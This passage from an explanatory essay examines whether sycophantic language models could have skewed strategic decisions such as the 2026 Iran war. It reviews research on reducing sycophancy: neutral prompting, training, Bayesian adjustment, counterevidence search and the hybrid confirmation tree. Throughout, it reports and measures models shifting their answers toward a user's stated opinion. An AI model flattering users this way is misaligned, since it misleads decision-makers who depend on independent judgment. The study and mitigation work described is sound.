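Other analysts reach similar conclusions. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* describes CIA warnings that had little effect on the White House, including one that hardliners could replace Khamenei. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* calls this pattern "permission capture", in which a leader receives sound intelligence but is swayed by people who make action seem easier. These people may include a foreign leader, a loyalist or an adviser who has learned that disagreeing has bad consequences.

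Permission capture and sycophantic AI both involve leaders hearing what they want to hear. The evidence for permission capture is much better because it includes dated meetings, named participants and specific statements. It also conflicts with part of Srivatsan's explanation. A warning about the strait cannot have stayed hidden in an annex if the country's top military officer raised it with the president.

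The reconstruction relies on anonymous interviews, and officials who took part in an unsuccessful war have reasons to want to be remembered as sceptics. It also describes conversations among senior people, who might not have known if junior American or Israeli staff had used a model to prepare a briefing. The account therefore explains what happened without AI, but does not rule out that AI contributed.

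AI may have contributed by speeding up targeting rather than by agreeing with users. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. The military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. A system that finds targets quickly can make a campaign look successful without providing evidence about whether the enemy will give in.

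### Asking Claude after the event

Alex de Waal, a researcher at Tufts University, tried to find out what a model would have advised on Iran. For the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, de Waal asked Claude to write a memo from the national security adviser to the president, using only public material dated 26 February 2026 or earlier.

Claude estimated a 10 to 15 percent chance of a rapid political collapse, a 40 to 50 percent chance of a prolonged regional war, and a 35 to 45 percent chance of a stalemate in which hardliners tightened their control. It also predicted that Iran would quickly close the strait. These forecasts were closer to the American intelligence assessment than to Netanyahu's briefing, and very different from the optimistic forecasts in Omar's article.

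De Waal ran the test after the war had begun, so Claude may have known what happened. De Waal checked that the memo's sources all predated the cut-off, but a model can use later knowledge to choose among older sources. De Waal also asked for risks and ways Iran might retaliate, and did not say in the prompt that the president favoured an attack. The test therefore examined how Claude answers a request for warnings, whereas the claim about the war concerns how a model answers someone hoping for encouragement.

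For a better test, researchers could use a model whose training ended before the war, with no access to later news, and give it the same evidence twice, once on behalf of a supporter of the attack and once on behalf of an opponent. If the model estimated a 12 percent chance of collapse both times, sycophancy would be an unlikely explanation for an optimistic forecast. If it estimated 50 percent for the supporter and 10 percent for the opponent, Marcus's suspicion would look much stronger. Neither result would show what military staff asked in February 2026.

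### The records that would settle such a case

No public record shows a language model's answer changing a strategic decision, in the Iran war or in any other case described here. To establish that one did, researchers would need the prompt, the user's prior view, the model's answer and the decision that followed.

Suppose an official thinks a hostile government has a 60 percent chance of falling if attacked. The official tells a model that a strike looks promising and asks for an assessment. The model puts the chance at 80 percent, and the official raises their estimate to 75 percent and recommends an attack.

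With the prompt, investigators could repeat the question without the official's opinion and see whether the model still answered 80 percent. They would need the same version of the model with the same access to data.

The official's estimate rose 15 points, from 60 percent before the consultation to 75 percent after it. An investigator who saw only the final figure could not tell whether the model had raised the official's estimate or lowered it from 90 percent. The first estimate has to be recorded before the conversation, because people who know how a war turned out may misremember what they expected.

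The decision record is needed because a changed estimate does not always change what someone does. If the official would have recommended an attack at anything above 50 percent, the recommendation would have been the same without the model. Dates matter too, because someone may already have decided before the model answers. Several of Trump's advisers told reporters, in an account carried by The Irish Times, that the president had effectively made up his mind weeks before the final meeting on 26 February. A model's answer in those last weeks could have affected the timing or the plan, but hardly the choice to go to war.

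A proposal in Just Security could supply part of this record. It would give Congress an account of what the intelligence agencies believed before the use of force, including their confidence, their disagreements and the assumptions behind the plan. The account would preserve the agencies' views but not the president's, and it would not include anyone's exchanges with a model.

The model's developer, Anthropic, may be unable to supply the missing information. Its officials told Defense One that they could not see how the military was using their tools, and that they learned only after the Venezuela raid that planners had used them for it. The prompts and answers, if anyone kept them, are probably on classified government systems. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, so the model itself may also become hard to obtain.

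## Tested ways to keep the model's judgment independent

Logs of prompts and answers help investigators after a decision has gone wrong. To keep the analyst's leaning out of the model's answer, an agency can change how analysts word their questions, how the model is trained, how analysts weigh evidence, or who gives a judgment first. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from tests on models alone. Researchers have tested one analytic technique on people, but with constructed problems. Of these remedies, they have tested only the hybrid confirmation tree on people's forecasts of real events, and they applied it to forecasts already made.

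### Asking instead of telling

In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) turned 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, into ten statements each. Some statements asserted the claim or its opposite, while others began with "I believe", "I am convinced" or equivalent phrases about "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two models graded each reply from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and three similar faults.

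| How the user put the claim | Sycophancy (log odds, compared with the average wording) |
|---|---|
| Neutral question | −2.93 |
| Plain statement | −0.14 |
| Belief | 0.72 |
| Conviction | 0.82 |

Most of the difference is between asking a question and making a statement. Phrasing a claim as a belief instead of stating it bare adds 0.86, and phrasing it as a conviction adds only another 0.10. Writing "I" instead of "the user" adds 0.22.

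The grading exaggerates the benefit of asking a neutral question. A reply cannot agree too much with an opinion the user has not given, so neutral questions would score low for sycophancy even if the substance of the replies were the same.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoid this problem by measuring the answer itself. They add a remark to a question, such as "It is probably the case" or "It is probably not the case", and count how often a model answers yes. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

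S = log₁₀ (share of yes answers when the remark favours yes / share when it favours no)

A score of 0 means the remark makes no difference. A score of 0.3 means the model answers yes twice as often when the remark favours yes, and a score of 1 means ten times as often.

Scores for the six models mostly rose with the certainty of the remark, and commands to consider a claim true had the most consistent effect. On debate questions, Google's small Gemma 3 model scored 0.86 when the command expressed certainty, which means it said yes about seven times as often. It scored 0.23 when a leading question expressed the same certainty, which means it said yes 1.7 times as often. Phrasing a remark as a question therefore reduces its influence, but a leading question can still change the answer.

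### Rewriting the border analyst's prompt

Suppose the analyst has typed this:

> I'm convinced these troop trains mean an attack. Consider the attached reports and tell me which signs confirm it.

A more neutral version would be:

> The attached reports describe troop trains heading for the border. Are they for an attack, an exercise or pressure short of war? Give each a probability, adding up to 100 percent. How probable would each report be under each explanation?

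The new prompt drops "I'm convinced", which reveals the analyst's view without giving any evidence. It also turns the claim into a question, the change with the largest effect in *Ask Don't Tell*. Naming three explanations keeps the model from comparing an attack only with calm. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 100 percent limits the bias toward "yes" that Spiro found, because the model can't overestimate every explanation at once.

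The request for confirming signs had to be replaced because even a model with no sycophancy would have answered it with one-sided evidence. The new prompt asks for the probabilities used in a likelihood ratio, which are how probable a report would be under each explanation. If the model judges the report equally probable under all three, the analyst can see that the report should barely change the odds.

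The prompt should keep the facts the analyst knows, such as that a brigade trains near the border every spring, and say where they come from. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models a note that supported the right answer to a question they had got wrong. When the prompt called it a reference note, the models corrected themselves 54 to 64 percent of the time on average. When the same note began with "I think", the figure fell to between 40 and 56 percent. Presenting a fact as sourced may therefore make a model more likely to use it.

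The rewrite takes the analyst a minute or two, but the analyst must first notice that the original draft was leading. Software can do this instead. Dubois and colleagues tested several automatic remedies on statements, and their estimates imply the following reductions in the odds that a reply scores above any given level of sycophancy.

| Remedy | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|
| One model turns the statement into a question, another answers it | 81% |
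| One model turns the statement into a question and answers it | 62% |
| Instruction to reply "without being sycophantic" | 46% |
| Model changes "I" to "the user" before answering | 21% |

The arrangement with two models probably works best because the answering model never sees the original statement. It requires an extra call to a model, and the rewriting could change the user's meaning. The researchers did not check whether the answers stayed accurate. They tested only single messages about health, relationships and hobbies, so the effect on a long exchange about troop movements is unknown.

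Telling a model not to be sycophantic is less dependable than the table suggests. In Bhalla and Gligorić's tests, this instruction made Llama 4 Scout follow the user's remark more, and made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 more inclined to contradict it. The instruction also had the least effect when users sounded most certain.

Their alternative puts ten worked examples in the prompt. Each example works through five steps: identifying what the user's remark suggests, considering what the answer would be if the remark had suggested the opposite, answering from general knowledge, answering again while ignoring the remark, and giving a final answer. On the debate questions, the examples brought most models' scores close to zero. Llama scored 0.06 when users were certain, but Gemma still scored 0.37. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict users, did so more, with its average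 falling from −0.06 to about −0.23.

Bhalla and Gligorić also checked whether the method makes a model ignore evidence. They gave only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, explicit evidence for or against a claim, and its answers still responded to it. The method makes every prompt longer, and they tested it on one-word answers, whereas an analyst would usually want a probability and an explanation.

### Training a model to hold its ground

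Developers can instead train the model to resist sycophancy. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reported that training on artificial examples made models less likely to repeat a user's wrong answer. The method worked best when the training data excluded claims that the model could not correctly label as true or false.

To see whether such training also makes models ignore good evidence, Ma and colleagues separately measured resistance to pressure and openness to evidence. They counted how often a model gave up a right answer after a user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" They also counted how often it corrected a wrong answer after receiving a helpful note. They then trained the four models to prefer replies that kept a right answer under pressure. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1, in percentage points.

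| Type of question | Giving in to pressure | Correcting a mistake after a reference note | Correcting a mistake after the same note from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Checking claims against sources | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

On questions about obscure facts, the training made the model both more resistant to pressure and more willing to accept evidence. On checking claims, the task closest to an analyst's work, the model's willingness to accept evidence fell by more than its resistance to pressure rose. The tests covered 16 combinations of four models and four question types. The training reduced giving in to pressure in 12 of them, but in 9 of those 12 it also made the model respond less well to evidence.

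Training on both goals at once helped, but failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive the two behaviours, which may be why developers find them hard to separate. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) gave the model separate rewards for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the supplied context, keeping a consistent position, avoiding mere agreement and being factually correct. This reduced sycophancy in all five models they trained, by up to 17 points on a test that used a kind of pressure not included in training.

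An agency should test whether any supposedly resistant model also responds to good evidence. It could give the model an unsupported claim that the trains carry an invasion force, then a well-sourced report that they carry a training brigade. The model should barely change its estimate after the claim but change it a lot after the report.

### Rewarding consistency with Bayes' rule

Atwell and colleagues tried three remedies based on the same Bayesian framework they used to measure sycophancy. One leaves the model alone and adjusts its probabilities afterwards. Using questions with known outcomes, it learns how often events happen when the model gives them a certain prior, and replaces the prior with that frequency. It then adjusts the posterior to match:

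new posterior odds = old posterior odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Adjusting only the prior made the model's answers less consistent with Bayes' rule, while adjusting both made them more consistent. But the method can't remove sycophancy. Suppose a model gives a deal a 50 percent chance at first, 60 percent after reading the evidence, and 72 percent if the user also expects a deal. If events it rates at 50 percent happen only 10 percent of the time, the method divides all three odds by nine, which gives 10, 14 and 22 percent. The user's opinion still multiplies the odds by about 1.7. Atwell and colleagues found almost identical sycophancy scores before and after the adjustment.

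Part of the improvement in consistency also comes from measuring error in percentage points. If Bayes' rule gave 75 percent in this example, the model's answer of 60 was 15 points too low. After the adjustment, the target is 25 percent and the answer is 14, so the error is only 11 points, although the target odds are still twice the model's. The adjustment is useful mainly because it corrects a model's poor priors, and it requires a set of similar questions with known outcomes, which analysts of rare crises lack.

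The other two remedies retrain the model. BayesSFT takes 600 of the model's own answers that came closest to Bayes' rule when the prompt contained no opinion, and trains it to give those answers whoever's opinion the prompt contains. BayesDPO shows it pairs of candidate answers and rewards the one closer to Bayes' rule. Neither needs human ratings, a known source of sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues tested both on a single very small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, asking it for each probability either once or five times. The table shows how far opinions moved its answers, in log odds.

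| Version | Shift toward a third party's opinion | Extra shift when the opinion is the user's | Total shift toward the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, asked once | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| BayesSFT, asked once | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| BayesDPO, asked once | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Original, asked five times | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| BayesSFT, asked five times | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| BayesDPO, asked five times | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

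BayesSFT removed most of the special treatment of the user, but it made the model much more responsive to anyone's opinion. When the researchers asked five times, the total shift toward the user's view rose by about half. An analyst would find this version more sycophantic in practice, although the measure that compares the user with a third party shows an improvement. BayesDPO is more promising because it reduced the total shift by about a third or more under both methods. Both kinds of training made the model's probabilities more consistent. An agency could apply this training only to a model whose weights it can modify, and nobody has shown that it works on a model strong enough to be worth consulting.

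### Making the model look for counterevidence

A neutral prompt does not help much if the model searches only for evidence that fits its own first guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on a version of Wason's number puzzle. In each of 45 rounds, the model guesses the hidden rule, proposes three numbers and learns whether they fit the rule.

Every model proposed more tests that fit its guess than tests that did not, at ratios from about 1.4 to 1 up to 7 to 1. The researchers then adapted two instructions that psychologists had developed for people.

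- **Think in opposites:** the model picks one property of its last test and proposes numbers with the opposite property. After a rising sequence, it might try a falling one.
- **Two goals:** the model looks for two rules, one for the sequences that fit and one for those that don't. A test meant to confirm the second rule also challenges the first.

With these instructions, the average success rate rose from 42 to 56 percent. Those figures match the six models that write out their reasoning before answering. The five that answer directly averaged 19 percent without help, 25 percent when told to think in opposites and 13 percent when given two goals. The two-goal instruction roughly doubled the text that the smallest reasoning model generated per turn, but barely changed the amount for the next size up.

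Choosing tests that would confirm their guesses explains only part of the models' failures. The largest Qwen model solved 41 percent of the puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning and 33 percent when it answered directly, even though a smaller share of its tests challenged its guess when it wrote out its reasoning.

Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on 72,000 turns in which a model had followed the "opposites" instruction, so that they would do the same without being told. They then tested them on a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine. The larger model's success rate rose from 57 to 77 percent, compared with 86 percent when the untrained model was given the instruction. The smaller model barely improved.

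An analyst could apply the idea to a model that searches reports. After finding units moving toward the border, the model would next search for units moving away, or for soldiers whose leave has not been cancelled. But these experiments had no human user, so they do not show that a person reading the results would reach a better judgment. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment with people, sequences chosen to contradict the participant's guess brought no clear gain over sequences chosen to fit it.

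### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a technique with the same purpose, called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA developed. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. The table below uses invented evidence.

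| Evidence | Attack | Exercise | Pressure short of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troop trains head for the border | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Weeks of public threats | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Field hospitals stay in their barracks | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |

The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, which here is pressure short of war. The troop trains don't affect the comparison because they fit every explanation. Zlotnick made the same point with a likelihood ratio of 1, and an analyst who collected only signs of an attack would miss it.

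The technique records less than a likelihood ratio does. Evidence that counts slightly against an explanation gets the same mark as evidence that nearly rules it out, and the table doesn't include prior probabilities. Three reports of one event could also receive three separate marks.

Trials of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses with people have been discouraging. Whitesmith (2019) tested the version taught to British intelligence analysts and found no statistically significant reduction in confirmation bias. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not on a constructed problem. They found mixed evidence on confirmation bias and signs that the technique may make judgments less consistent and less accurate. Analysts trained in it also skipped some of the steps, so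 the trial measured the technique as analysts use it rather than as Heuer designed it.

Having a language model fill in the table could address the skipped steps, because the model would not get tired. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for how well models come up with hypotheses in advance, includes the technique among its structured methods. *GroundWork* (2026) is a tool that helps people compare arguments drawn from a collection of documents. In its intelligence scenario, an analyst writes two competing five-year judgments and evaluates both against the documents. The tool's evaluation used example scenarios and expert feedback, which can show whether it meets a need but not whether it reduces bias.

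A model could also make the technique worse. If the prompt reveals which explanation the analyst favours, the model may mark doubtful items as consistent with that explanation, and a complete table would make this bias look like the result of systematic analysis. A useful trial would randomly assign analysts to fill in the table themselves, receive one from a model told which explanation they favour, or receive one from a model not told this. Comparing the analysts' probabilities before and after would show whether the table corrected their judgments.

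### Separating the judgments before comparing them

The simplest procedural change is for analysts to write down a probability before they open the chat. Experimenters have used this to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI, but it does not stop people from revising toward bad advice. The executives who forecast Nvidia's share price recorded a figure first, and those who then consulted ChatGPT still ended up less accurate. Writing down the first estimate protects the analyst's judgment only if the agency uses that estimate.

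Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a procedure that does use it:

1. One person and a model answer the same yes-or-no question independently.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

If each person is right with probability h, the model is right with probability m, and all their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

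hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m

The terms cover the three ways to succeed: the first person and the model are both right, only the first person is right and the second person sides with them, or only the model is right and the second person sides with it.

In the earlier example of 200 border crises, the analyst was right 60 percent of the time and the independent aid 80 percent. The formula gives 74 percent, or about 149 right answers, compared with the 140 the analyst got by switching in half of all disagreements. A majority vote among three such analysts would be right 65 percent of the time. It would also need an average of 2.48 people per question, even if the third voted only to break a tie, while the procedure would need 1.44.

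Those gains depend on hiding the analyst's answer from the model. The table shows the same procedure with the sycophantic model from that example, which agrees with the analyst's answer in three-quarters of the cases where it would otherwise disagree.

| Out of 200 cases | Model has not seen the analyst's answer | Sycophantic model has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with a right answer | 96 | 114 |
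| Model agrees with a wrong answer | 16 | 64 |
| Second analyst decides | 88 | 22 |
| Final answer is right | 149 | 127 |

With the sycophantic model, the agency would approve four times as many shared mistakes. It would also call the second analyst only a quarter as often, and might take that as a sign that the procedure was working well.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on six existing sets of human and machine answers, two of them about geopolitical events. The set from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition had 1,055 forecasts by 111 online workers on 52 questions, and its machine answers came from a statistical model. The set from ForecastBench had 21,302 forecasts by 500 members of the public on 422 questions, and its machine answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers formed pairs of people, put the machine's answer between them and worked out what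 the procedure would have decided.

The procedure beat a majority vote of three people by 10.4 percentage points in the first set and 4.5 in the second. In the first set it also needed 28 percent fewer human judgments. People's answers in that set were far more similar to one another than to the machine's, so a second person would often have repeated the first one's mistake. In both sets the procedure also did better than a vote of 15 people.

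The procedure never beat the model alone, in these or the other four sets. The formula shows why this is common. If analysts are right 60 percent of the time, the procedure beats both the model and the majority vote only when the model's accuracy is between 60 and about 69 percent. Above that, the second analyst too often overrules the model when it is right. An agency that used one of the strongest forecasting systems of late 2026 would probably lose some accuracy by having a person approve every answer. That loss may be acceptable for a decision about war, since someone has to answer for the decision and may have information the model lacks.

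The researchers also simplified the forecasts by turning every probability into a yes or a no, so a person's forecasts of 51 percent and 95 percent counted as the same answer. For the model, they chose the cut-off that made the procedure most accurate, although the results held up when they chose it on some questions and tested it on others. An agency can set the cut-off according to how harmful it considers missed attacks and false alarms. If any model forecast above 20 percent counts as "attack", the model's answer will contradict more analysts who see no danger, and the agency will miss fewer attacks but have more false alarms.

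The people in these data were not professional analysts, and none of them knew that anyone would combine their answers. The second person answered independently, unaware of any disagreement. In an office, a second analyst asked to weigh in knows that the model has contradicted a colleague, and may side with either one. To keep the second answer independent, as it was in the test, the agency would have to send the second analyst the original question and reports without either answer. It would also have to send some questions on which the first analyst and the model agreed, so that the request itself didn't reveal a disagreement.
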